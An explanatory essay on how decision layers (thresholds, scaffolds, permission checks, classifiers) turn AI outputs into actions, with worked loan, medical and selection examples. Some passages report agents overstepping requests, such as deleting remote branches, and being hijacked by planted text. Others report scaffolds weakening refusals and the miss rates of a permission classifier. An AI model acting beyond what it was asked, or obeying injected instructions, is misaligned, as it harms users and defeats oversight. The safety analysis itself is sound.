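# The decision layer between AI model outputs and actions as a source of misalignment

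## What stands between a model's output and an action

An AI model produces an output, such as a number, a ranking or a piece of text. Other parts of the system, together called its decision layer, turn that output into an action, such as refusing a loan, sounding an alarm or deleting a file. This layer includes the cut-off a lender applies to a credit score and the software that runs a command a language model has written. A system can do harm because its model is wrong, but also because it applies a badly set cut-off to a sound output or runs a command nobody approved. In the last two cases, a better model may not help.

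Suppose a statistical model uses a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate a 12% probability of default. The bank refuses anyone above 10%, so its software sends a refusal. The 12% estimate alone doesn't require that decision. If the bank earns 100 on a loan that is repaid and loses 900 on one that isn't, its expected gain from this applicant is 0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 900 = −20, and the expected gain is zero at a risk of exactly 10%. If the bank charges more interest, so that a repaid loan earns 150, and the applicant's risk stays the same, the expected gain rises to +24 and the bank should make the loan. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, use a similar loan example to separate two jobs that often fall to different departments or companies: supplying an accurate probability and deciding what to do about it. The decision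 also depends on the interest rate, the loss on a default and what else the bank could do with the money.

A coding agent goes through the same steps, though they are harder to see. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can act on files, websites or other programs. A programmer asks one to tidy up a project. The model receives the request and a list of files, and answers with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and specifies how to use it. Here, it is a command to delete a folder of old builds. The folder remains until other code carries out the command, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, a guide to building on its Claude models.

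According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, checks the request in a fixed order. Small programs inspect the call first, followed by rules that forbid an action, rules that require asking for approval, the session's permission mode, rules that allow an action, and finally a function that can refer the decision to a person. The same command can have different outcomes depending on the rules and the mode. A rule that forbids the deletion blocks it in every mode. Without such a rule, the mode for accepting edits lets it run without asking if the folder is inside the working directory. The default mode asks for approval unless a rule already allows the deletion, and the "don't ask" mode refuses it where the default mode would have asked.

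### The layer and its parts

Both cases fit one formula:

action = d(f(x), c)

Here x is the input, f is the model, f(x) is its output and d is the decision layer. The context, c, is whatever else the action depends on, such as the interest rate at the bank or the permission mode in the coding agent. Scantamburlo and colleagues use much the same formulation, with a decision function that takes the prediction and sometimes a person's group as inputs.

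The layer has several kinds of part, and few systems have all of them.

- A threshold, or cut-off, is the score at which the action changes.
- A decision rule is any fixed procedure that leads from outputs to actions. A threshold is one; "take the best option" and "refuse automatically if the file is incomplete" are others.
- A tool wrapper is the code that receives a tool call, fills in its details, runs it and reports back to the model.
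- A permission check lets a proposed action run or blocks it. A rule, a person or a classifier (a program that sorts cases into kinds) can do the checking.
- A scaffold is the software around a language model that sets its instructions, context, tools, memory and loop.

Many researchers call the scaffold a harness. Some use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it, but Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that agents keep reassembling their instructions and tools during a run, so the two overlap. The paper divides the harness into eight functions: planning, context and memory, tool interfaces, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checking and logging, and the handling of retries and time limits.

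The finer division helps separate parts that look alike, such as sandboxes and permissions. A sandbox is a technical limit on what the agent's code can reach, while permissions determine which actions inside that limit need approval. If an agent destroys the wrong files in its own workspace, the permissions have failed even though the sandbox is intact. Approval rules cannot contain code that has escaped the sandbox. When a vendor advertises "a security layer", customers cannot tell which of these failures they are exposed to.

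Agents also need an addition to the formula, because an agent acts repeatedly and each action changes what the model receives next. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for office agents, divides such a system into three parts: a model, a harness and the environment the agent acts on, such as a folder of files or a database. At turn t the environment is in state s_t. The harness builds an observation o_t from that state and the history, and passes it to the model. The model returns text and sometimes an action request a_t. The harness checks the request and runs it if the rules permit, the environment moves to s_{t+1}, and the loop repeats. The layer therefore supplies x as well as acting on f(x). It also limits which mistakes are possible, since a model without write access cannot damage a file, whatever it outputs.

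### Errors, misalignment and wrong goals

A score is a number that a model gives to a case, often an estimated probability. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the outcome occurs, so that 12 in 100 applicants given a 12% chance of default do default. Anyone with the records can check this without knowing how the bank uses the scores. False positives and false negatives, however, exist only once the bank sets a cut-off. If the bank is trying to detect default, a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is a borrower who got the loan and defaulted.

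Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of a hundred loan applicants a 12% chance of default. If the bank refuses everyone above 10%, it turns away all hundred, including 88 who would have repaid. Whether that is a fault depends on how much harm is done by refusing good borrowers and by lending to people who default, and on who bears it. If the bank raises the cut-off to 15%, the scores don't change, but the 88 get their loans and the bank takes on 12 defaults. *Patterns, predictions, and actions (2021)*, a machine learning textbook, makes the point that a yes-or-no rule always draws a boundary between one group of people and the rest, and that this boundary is more than a technical artefact when the consequences are serious. In credit scoring, it is a legal question whether a score that lenders follow mechanically is itself a decision.

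In AI safety, "misalignment" often means that a model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the word in this sense and lists misalignment as one of four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The other three are that the agent is overeager to help and does more than the user would approve, that it misjudges what a command will affect, and that text an attacker has planted in a file or web page hijacks it. An agent can act dangerously without a hidden goal. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of some code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

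A system, as distinct from its model, is misaligned when its actions depart from what the people responsible for it intend or would endorse, whatever the cause. The branch deletion is one example. Another is a bank that raises its interest rates but forgets to adjust its cut-off, so it keeps turning away customers it now wants. The bank's system is misaligned even though its model is accurate and has essentially no goals.

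### When the layer causes a harm

When a model has no bad goal, harm may come from the decision layer or from a mistake by the model. A fixed-model comparison can separate the two by keeping the model, the requests and the circumstances the same, changing only the decision layer, and measuring the harm again. If the harm changes, the layer caused the change. The bank can do this easily by running last year's scores through two cut-offs and counting the refused applicants who would have repaid under each, though no one can be sure whether people who never got a loan would have repaid it.

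Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both on their own and inside each of five scaffolds that other researchers had built for scientific work. In the plainest condition, they sent each request as written three times and counted a failure if any of the answers was harmful. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests on its own, 20% inside the scaffold ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. Another scaffold, STELLA, made no difference. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were the same throughout.

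The 70-point rise with DrugAgent is a layer-caused harm by this definition, but it also depended on the model, since the same scaffold produced no rise with GPT-6-Luna. *HarnessRisk (2026)*, a benchmark of 128 agent workflows, likewise found that safety rankings of models can change substantially from one harness to another. A developer could therefore have removed the harm by replacing either the model or the scaffold, which is one reason researchers dispute where safety resides. Lee and colleagues changed the whole scaffold at once, so they did not establish whether its instructions, the added context, the repeated calls or the tools caused the rise.

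### Where the line runs

Holding a model fixed requires knowing what belongs to it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers, laws and technical standards and found that the boundary between model and system is often ambiguous. They define a model as its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and a system as a model plus an interface, the configuration and any other components. The European Commission takes a compatible view of agents under the EU's AI Act, where an agent typically contains a model and counts as a system because it has an interface. This distinction settles most cases, but four need a closer look.

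The system prompt is the standing text of instructions that a deployer places ahead of the user's messages. It contains no trained parameters, so it falls in the layer. Companies and courts have drawn the line there too. When xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, the company blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt and not the underlying language model, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app that ran on another firm's model, of producing obscene material. They argued that the model had been capable of such content all along. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at the altered system prompts, the safety settings and the design of the app, and found that the developers had shaped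 the behaviour on purpose. (On that finding the harm came from the layer, but the system was doing what its makers intended, so it was not misaligned with them.)

A system prompt, however, only changes the input x, so its effect depends on how the model responds. An instruction such as "never delete files without asking" is therefore not a permission check. Gertler and colleagues class it as context that the model can see, and count only controls outside the model's discretion as enforcement.

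Sampling temperature is a smaller component but harder to classify. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Software then draws one, and the temperature controls how often it draws something other than the most likely token. Sun and colleagues treat temperature as a setting outside the model, since it has no trained parameters and anyone running the model can change it after deployment. Under the formula above, drawing a token at a given temperature is a small decision rule, because it turns probabilities into a choice. But a customer who pays to use the model over the internet may receive only finished text, so to them the draw looks like part of f. Either classification works if a comparison uses the same temperature on both sides, as Lee and colleagues did in their plain-request test by using 0.6 with and without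 the scaffold.

A human who approves every suggestion is part of the layer and has the same effect on actions as a rule that runs every suggestion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes a study with 1,053 paid testers in which a vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may be narrower in ordinary work, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic was arguing for its classifier. A careful reviewer is part of the layer too, but has knowledge that the software lacks and, unlike a threshold, can answer for the decision afterwards.

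The classifier in that study is itself a language model, so the two ways of drawing the line give different answers. It is a model by construction, since Sun and colleagues say that a filter may count as one if it has trained parameters. But its position makes it a permission check, because it stands between another model's request and the action. Position matters in a fixed-model comparison because the model to hold fixed is the one that proposes the action, while an engineer can swap the classifier.

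The classifier also has a decision layer of its own. In the version that Anthropic's engineers first described, it makes a quick first pass with an instruction to err towards blocking. That pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason before answering. Without any retraining, adding the second pass reduced needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17% on a small set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

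Sun and colleagues concede that their boundaries "could be deemed arbitrary", and the way companies train models partly supports this criticism. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs that use particular formats for tool calls, and reports that Claude uses tools with these formats more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. The model's weights therefore encode part of the interface. If an engineer replaces such a tool with a custom one, only the layer changes, but the model is also working in conditions further from those it was trained in, so a comparison of the two tools will measure both effects.

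Nothing about software forces the line to run in one place. Sun and colleagues would keep it only as long as it matches real differences in who controls what. That seems the right test. For example, a bank can change its cut-off in an afternoon, while a new scoring model takes a development project. People making claims about safety have to state where they draw the line. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case (2026)* shows the confusion that can result when they don't. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument that its AI would be safe in a given use, and the outside reviewers could not tell from it whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails.

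## How a threshold turns a probability into an action

The 10% cut-off in the loan example follows from what the bank earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. The same reasoning gives a cut-off for any yes-or-no action that depends on a probability.

### From costs to a cut-off

Let p be the probability that a case is positive, meaning for instance that the applicant will default or that the patient has the disease. Acting on a negative case is a false alarm and costs C_FP. Failing to act on a positive case is a miss and costs C_FN. Both costs are relative to the right action for that case, which therefore costs nothing. Then

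expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of not acting = p × C_FN

The two are equal when p reaches

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and acting is cheaper at any higher probability. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, t = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. For the bank, a false alarm forgoes 100 and a miss loses 900, which gives 10% again. When a repaid loan earns 150, the cut-off should move to 150/1,050, or about 14%.

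The threshold t depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two kinds of error. A surgeon may be unable to quantify the harm of a missed tumour, but can still say how many needless operations would be acceptable to avoid missing one, and that number determines t.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975 for a doctor who must decide whether to treat and has no further test to order. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), they wrote the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing B with C_FN and H with C_FP gives the formula above. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi) explains that the formula assumes a single possible illness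 and a well-defined, effective treatment. It adds that people find it hard to measure how much they value each outcome.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule for machine learning and stressed that the best action may not be the one that suits the more likely outcome. A card company, for instance, may be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. In his example, the company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is legitimate. The cut-off therefore depends on the size of the payment. The company should refuse a $20 payment if the probability of fraud is above 34%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

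### Net benefit

The formula settles one case at a time. To judge a cut-off across a population, Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure called net benefit:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of positive cases that lead to action, FP is the number of negative cases that do, and n is the number of people assessed. The factor t/(1 − t) equals C_FP/C_FN, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as detected cases. At t = 0.1 it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one detected case.

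Suppose a model scores 1,000 people, of whom 50 have a disease, and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm.

| Rule | People flagged | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher cut-off | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.022 |
| Lower cut-off | 500 | 46 | 454 | −0.004 |
| Flag everybody | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | −0.056 |

The lower cut-off finds 92% of the cases, against 60% for the higher one, so a clinic that looked only at missed cases would choose it. Under these costs, however, it is worse than switching the system off. It adds 400 people to the flagged group, but only 16 of them, or 4%, have the disease, and acting is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 10%. Both rows use the same model and scores, so the cut-off accounts for the whole difference. Which cut-off is better also depends on the costs, and the lower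 one would be better if a miss cost more than 24 times as much as a false alarm.

A rearrangement by Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, makes such results easier to check. If s is the share of people flagged and r is the share of flagged people who are cases, then

NB = s/(1 − t) × (r − t)

A cut-off therefore beats flagging nobody only when r is above t. In the example, r is 30% at the higher cut-off and 9.2% at the lower one, just short of the required 10%. By a similar argument, a cut-off beats flagging everybody only when the share of cases among the people it leaves out is below t.

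Hoessly also recommends reporting the uncertainty in net benefit. In the example, with 1,000 people, the lower cut-off's net benefit of −0.004 has a standard error of about 0.007, so a study of this size could not establish that the lower cut-off is worse than flagging nobody. It could establish that the lower cut-off is worse than the higher one, because the gap of 0.027 between them is about six times its own standard error.

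The weight in the table stays at 1/9 while the cut-off moves, since moving the cut-off does not change how bad a miss is. A decision curve instead plots net benefit over a range of thresholds t, using each t both as the cut-off and to set the weight. Each point on the curve therefore shows the net benefit for someone whose cut-off matches how they weigh the two kinds of error. The plot also has a line for flagging nobody, which is flat at zero, and one for flagging everybody, which falls to zero when t equals the share of cases. A model is worth using at the thresholds where its curve lies above both lines.

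All of this depends on t reflecting the harms and benefits of the particular action. Thresholds go wrong in four common ways: they are based on the wrong harms and benefits, set to match staff capacity, taken from a place with a different base rate, or applied to miscalibrated scores.

### Costs, capacity and base rates

Many systems make assumptions that nobody chose about how bad each kind of error is. Standard learning methods maximise accuracy, the share of cases they classify correctly, which Elkan notes implies a threshold of 0.5. By the formula, 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, that would mean counting a needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction as equal to a missed cancer that kills. Researchers also use accuracy to evaluate classifiers. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores,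 Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them.

Other researchers choose the threshold from the data, often by maximising the Youden index, which is the share of positives flagged plus the share of negatives left alone, minus one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that this implicitly makes the share of cases in the data the best threshold, however harmful each kind of error is. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations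 for each one on a malignant tumour. In the validation data, 49% of the 894 women had a malignant tumour, so this method would imply a threshold of 49%, which treats a missed cancer as roughly as bad as one needless operation.

Clinicians from different countries chose thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%, which means accepting 19 needless operations per malignant tumour at the low end and 1.5 at the high end. They disagreed about how bad each error is, and more data on tumours cannot settle that disagreement.

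A threshold can also weigh harms and benefits correctly but be applied to the wrong probability. Suppose a blood-thinning drug seriously harms 2% of the people who take it and prevents 80% of clots, that a clot is as bad as the harm, and that 20% of untreated people with the underlying disease get one. Treatment is expected to do more good than harm if the probability of the disease is above 0.02/(0.8 × 0.2) = 12.5%. If a model instead estimates the probability of a clot, the threshold is 0.02/0.8 = 2.5%. A hospital that applied the 12.5% threshold to the probability of a clot would withhold the drug from everyone between 2.5% and 12.5%, even though they would all be expected to benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive both thresholds and show that the one for the outcome is never higher than the one for the disease.

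Recording costs incorrectly can also lead to bad decisions. Elkan takes a well-known set of German loan records whose published costs are 5 for approving a defaulter, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 otherwise. These costs make no sense as accounts, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The mistake is harmless here. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that adding a constant to both costs for the same kind of customer changes no decision, so the bank should still refuse applicants whose probability of default is above 1/6. But if the bank counted the profit of 1 twice, as a loss on refusal and a gain on approval, this cut-off would rise to 2/7 and the bank would lend to people it should refuse.

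Capacity, rather than costs, often sets the cut-off. A hospital whose nurses can follow up 40 sepsis alerts a day may act on the day's 40 highest scores. The cut-off then moves with the number of patients and how ill they are, so on a quiet day the nurses visit people at very low risk, and on a bad day they may not reach someone at 30% risk. Flores and colleagues treat a fixed quota as a separate kind of problem, because whether one person gets attention depends on everyone else's score. They point out that taking the highest scores is sound only if more people would benefit than the quota allows. In the table above, a team that filled all 500 of its follow-up slots would do worse than one that stopped at 100. A staff shortage can justify a higher cut-off than the costs imply, although more cases will be missed, but spare capacity doesn't justify a lower one.

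A threshold that works in one place can fail in another where the disease is rarer or more common. Elkan proved how a probability should change when the share of positives, the base rate, moves from b to b′ while positives and negatives each look the same as before. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), his result is

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Suppose a clinic where 5% of patients have a disease uses a model to estimate each patient's risk and treats those who score 10% or higher, because treatment is worthwhile from that risk upwards. If a screening programme where 1% have the disease copies the model and cut-off, a person with a score of 10% has a true risk of only about 2%. Among people at the cut-off, the programme gets about 47 false alarms per case, although treatment is worthwhile only with nine or fewer. At a specialist centre where 20% have the disease, the same score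 corresponds to a risk of about 35%, so the copied cut-off leaves people untreated at more than three times the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

The threshold for true risk is still 10% in all three places, because the costs are the same. Engineers can correct the scores with Elkan's formula, or leave the scores alone and move the cut-off to about 37% in the screening programme and 2% at the specialist centre. Both repairs lead to the same actions, and both assume that only the base rate differs, which is doubtful if, say, the specialist centre sees more advanced disease.

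### When the scores are miscalibrated

If scores are calibrated, the share of positives among cases that score below a cut-off t is at most t. This is because the share equals the average score of those cases, and all of their scores are below t. For example, if a filter lets through every message with a calibrated score under 5%, at most 5% of the messages it lets through should be harmful.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, prove a version that also covers scores that are off. Let m(S) be the true share of positives among cases with score S. Then, with both averages taken over cases below t,

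R(t) = average of S + average of (m(S) − S)

Calibration makes the second term zero. If the model underestimates risk in this region, the term is positive and the bound fails. For example, the filtered messages might have an average score of 3% while 12% of them are harmful, which makes the second term nine percentage points.

Messoudi and Mansar measured how often the bound fails on six datasets. The tasks were blocking harmful prompts, catching attacks and unsafe agent behaviour, and discarding irrelevant documents. Most of the models were "System One" models, which return a score instead of text and which developers offer for quick automatic decisions. They set the cut-off equal to the risk they were willing to accept, between 5% and 50%, which would be safe if the scores were calibrated. In 105 of 250 tests, the share of positives below the cut-off exceeded that limit, in one case by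 73 percentage points.

Chance explains part of that count, since a cut-off whose true risk equals the limit would still exceed it in about half of all samples. The average overshoot, a more informative measure, was 7.1 points, compared with 1.2 points when the researchers picked the cut-off using labelled examples from the same task.

Miscalibration made some systems too cautious instead. On one set of prompts, a model called Jev with a cut-off of 15% let through only 69% of the harmless prompts, and 3.3% of everything it let through was harmful. A procedure called Learn Then Test tries cut-offs on labelled data and keeps those for which it can statistically rule out excessive risk. For the same scores, it found a higher cut-off that let through 97% of the harmless prompts at a risk of 12.8%, still within the limit. Over all the tests, the procedure exceeded the limit in 12 of 153 cases,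 but in another 129 it could not certify any cut-off. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, it needs at least 45 labelled cases below the cut-off, even if none of them is positive.

The harm from miscalibration also depends on the threshold. If a model overestimates risk, it flags people whose true risk is below t, which lowers the average true risk of the flagged group. Hoessly explains that when t is above the base rate, overestimation is more likely to make the model worse than flagging nobody. If a model underestimates risk, it fails to flag people whose true risk is high. This is most dangerous when t is low and flagging everybody may be the better policy.

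Someone who expects miscalibration but doesn't know its direction might do better with a different cut-off. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) consider a treatment with a threshold of 5%, which means a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a patient with a predicted risk of 4%. If that prediction could be off by ten points either way, the true risk lies between 0% and 14%. Treating a patient with no risk loses one unit, whereas not treating a patient at 14% loses an expected 0.14 × 19 − 0.86 = 1.8 units compared with treating. Treatment is therefore the safer choice, even though the score is below the threshold. If the error is at most two points, not treating is safer, so the argument for treating below the threshold depends on errors that are large relative to the threshold. Rothblum and Yona derive the cut-off that minimises the worst-case loss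 for a given amount of miscalibration, and it improved decisions in some tests on brain-injury data.

Correcting the scores is the more direct remedy when enough outcomes have been recorded. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work showing that choosing the best threshold for a miscalibrated model amounts to recalibrating it. A hospital can therefore compensate for a fault in the model by adjusting the threshold in the decision layer.

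### Calibrated overall, harmful in both groups

A model can be calibrated across a whole population yet make opposite errors in different subgroups. Hoessly constructs an example with 50 men and 50 women, a threshold of 0.5 and a model that gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Group | Score | People | True risk | Expected cases | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | Treat |
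| Women | 0.8 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 | Treat |
| Men | 0.2 | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | Don't treat |
| Women | 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | Don't treat |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, since 40 of the 50 people with a score of 0.8 are cases (80%), as are 10 of the 50 with a score of 0.2 (20%). At a threshold of 0.5, a false alarm weighs as much as a detected case, so the model's net benefit is (40 − 10)/100 = 0.30. Treating everybody and treating nobody both have a net benefit of zero.

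Among the men, however, doctors treat ten people, of whom only four are ill. That gives a net benefit of (4 − 6)/50 = −0.04, so treating no men would be better. Among the women, they treat 40 and leave out ten, six of whom are ill. The net benefit is (36 − 4)/50 = 0.64, which is lower than the (42 − 8)/50 = 0.68 from treating every woman. In both groups, the model does worse than a policy that needs no model. A doctor who ignored the scores and treated every woman and no men would achieve a net benefit of 0.34 for the whole population, compared with the model's 0.30.

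The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that the problem can occur, not how often it does. A developer who checked calibration and net benefit across the whole population would see no sign of it. Checking the flagged and unflagged cases separately within each group makes it obvious.

A common argument for calibration is that it lets a clinic use the same threshold for everyone. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) make this argument in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, then show how hard it is to achieve calibration across several populations. They study predictors trained to minimise the highest loss in any of those populations, often for the sake of fairness. Even the best such predictor can be well calibrated for some populations and badly calibrated for others. Rothblum and Yona favour predictors with bounded calibration errors in many subgroups at once. This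 would rule out large errors like those in Hoessly's example, provided that the developers included the subgroup in question.

### Choosing a model for the thresholds people use

Developers usually compare models by their AUC, or area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a particular threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for a model that ranks cases no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Only the order of the scores affects it, so the AUC is the same for both cut-offs in the example of 1,000 people. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but no woman could then reach the 10% threshold, so surgeons would never recommend the advanced operation.

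A model with worse probabilities can also have a higher AUC. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models of prostate cancer risk, one with an AUC of 0.67 and some miscalibration, and the other with an AUC of 0.61. Van Calster and colleagues still recommend reporting AUC, alongside a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit, and a plot of the scores for cases and non-cases. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC for quotas whose size varies, where the order of the list determines who gets help.

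For decisions about one person at a time, they argue for measures that depend on the probabilities themselves. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 0 or 1. Mathematically, it equals the average cost of a model's errors over every threshold from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017 that most of those thresholds are ones no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues accept the point and average over a plausible range only, from a to b:

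1. Raise every score below a to a, and lower every score above b to b.
2. Compute the Brier score with these adjusted scores.
3. Subtract the error that a perfect model would have after the same adjustment, and divide by b − a.

If b is 3%, scores of 20% and 90% count the same, because both lead to treatment at every threshold in the range.

One test of this approach used breast cancer data. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk, but guidance on the risk threshold has varied from 1.66% to 3%. Of four models, a logistic regression that included breast density had the highest AUC, 0.606. The fourth model, trained with an internal threshold of 2%, had an AUC of 0.591 and the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, however, its average loss was 18% lower than theirs. A hospital that chose by AUC or the ordinary Brier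 score would have passed over the model that performed best for the tamoxifen decision.

This result comes from a single dataset, though the ranking held when the researchers moderately changed the ends of the range. The fourth model's errors do much more harm at higher thresholds, so a clinic that reused its scores for a riskier treatment would probably do worse than with any of the other three models. Tuning scores to one range also loses a convenience of calibrated scores, which a hospital, an insurer and a patient can each combine with their own judgment of how bad each kind of error is.

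## Why picking the highest-scoring option magnifies errors

Many systems score several options and act on the one with the highest score, rather than comparing each option to a threshold. For example, a company may fund the project with the best forecast, or a chatbot may send the best-rated of several drafts. An option is more likely to be chosen if its score is too high, so the chosen option's score is usually an overestimate.

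### The optimizer's curse

Imagine a company with ten possible projects that would all earn the same profit, though nobody knows this. Its analysts estimate each profit with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $1 million. If the company picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will be $1.54 million too high on average. With a hundred projects, the figure rises to $2.51 million.

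No single estimate is biased. If the company drew a project by lot, the estimate for that project would be right on average. The rule of taking the highest creates the error, and the same thing can happen with any set of unbiased estimates. Let V_i be the estimate for option i and μ_i its true value. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is really best. Then

E[V_i*] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_i*]

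The first step holds because the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for b, the second because the estimates are unbiased, and the third because no option is better than b. The errors need not be normally distributed or independent.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The effect is largest when the options are equally good. With three equal options, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation and to 0.07 when they differ by three, because the best option is then chosen 98% of the time. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), published after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original paper had put the middle figure at 0.22, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly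 than they first thought as the differences between options grow.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, and nothing else distinguishes the options, picking the highest estimate is still the company's best choice, even though the result will disappoint it. The harm comes when the company also uses that estimate to decide whether to act. Suppose every project would only break even, and the company goes ahead if the best estimate shows a profit above $1 million. With one project to consider, it would go ahead by mistake 16% of the time. With ten projects, the same analysts and the same cut-off, it would do so 82% of the time.

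### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a view of how good such options usually are. If true values vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the estimate's error has variance σ², and both are normal, then

adjusted estimate = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

This adjustment moves noisier estimates further toward the mean. Suppose projects of this kind earn $2 million on average, with a standard deviation of $1 million. Project A is estimated at $5 million with a standard error of $2 million, and project B at $4 million with a standard error of $0.5 million. The adjusted figures are $2.6 million for A and $3.6 million for B, so the company should choose B. The adjustment also removes the expected disappointment, because each adjusted figure is the average true value of projects with that estimate and reliability.

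This works only if the prior and the error sizes are about right. A company with records of past forecasts and results can estimate both. Without such records, it can estimate the prior from the spread of the current options, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this method, as did the blogger's own paper a year later. The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that valuing the winner accurately requires a different correction from minimising regret, the loss from failing to pick the best option.

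### Quantilizers

Shrinking cannot correct for a harm that the score leaves out and whose size nobody knows. *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If crashing the market is the most profitable plan, a system that picks the highest-scoring option will choose it. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that limits this danger and doesn't require anyone to describe the harm in advance.

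A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D that people trust, such as the actions a human trader might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random, in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q approaches zero it converges on the highest-scoring action the human might take.

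The safety guarantee follows in two lines. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and c(a) ≥ 0 for the cost that the score leaves out. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any remaining action by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The last sum is the expected cost under the base distribution D, so with q = 0.1 the quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that amount. If one in 10,000 of the human trader's plans would cause a crash costing $1 billion, the human's expected cost is $100,000. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1 million, and it is that high only if every crash plan scores in the top tenth. A system that always picks the highest-scoring plan could pick a crash plan every time, for an expected cost of $1 billion.

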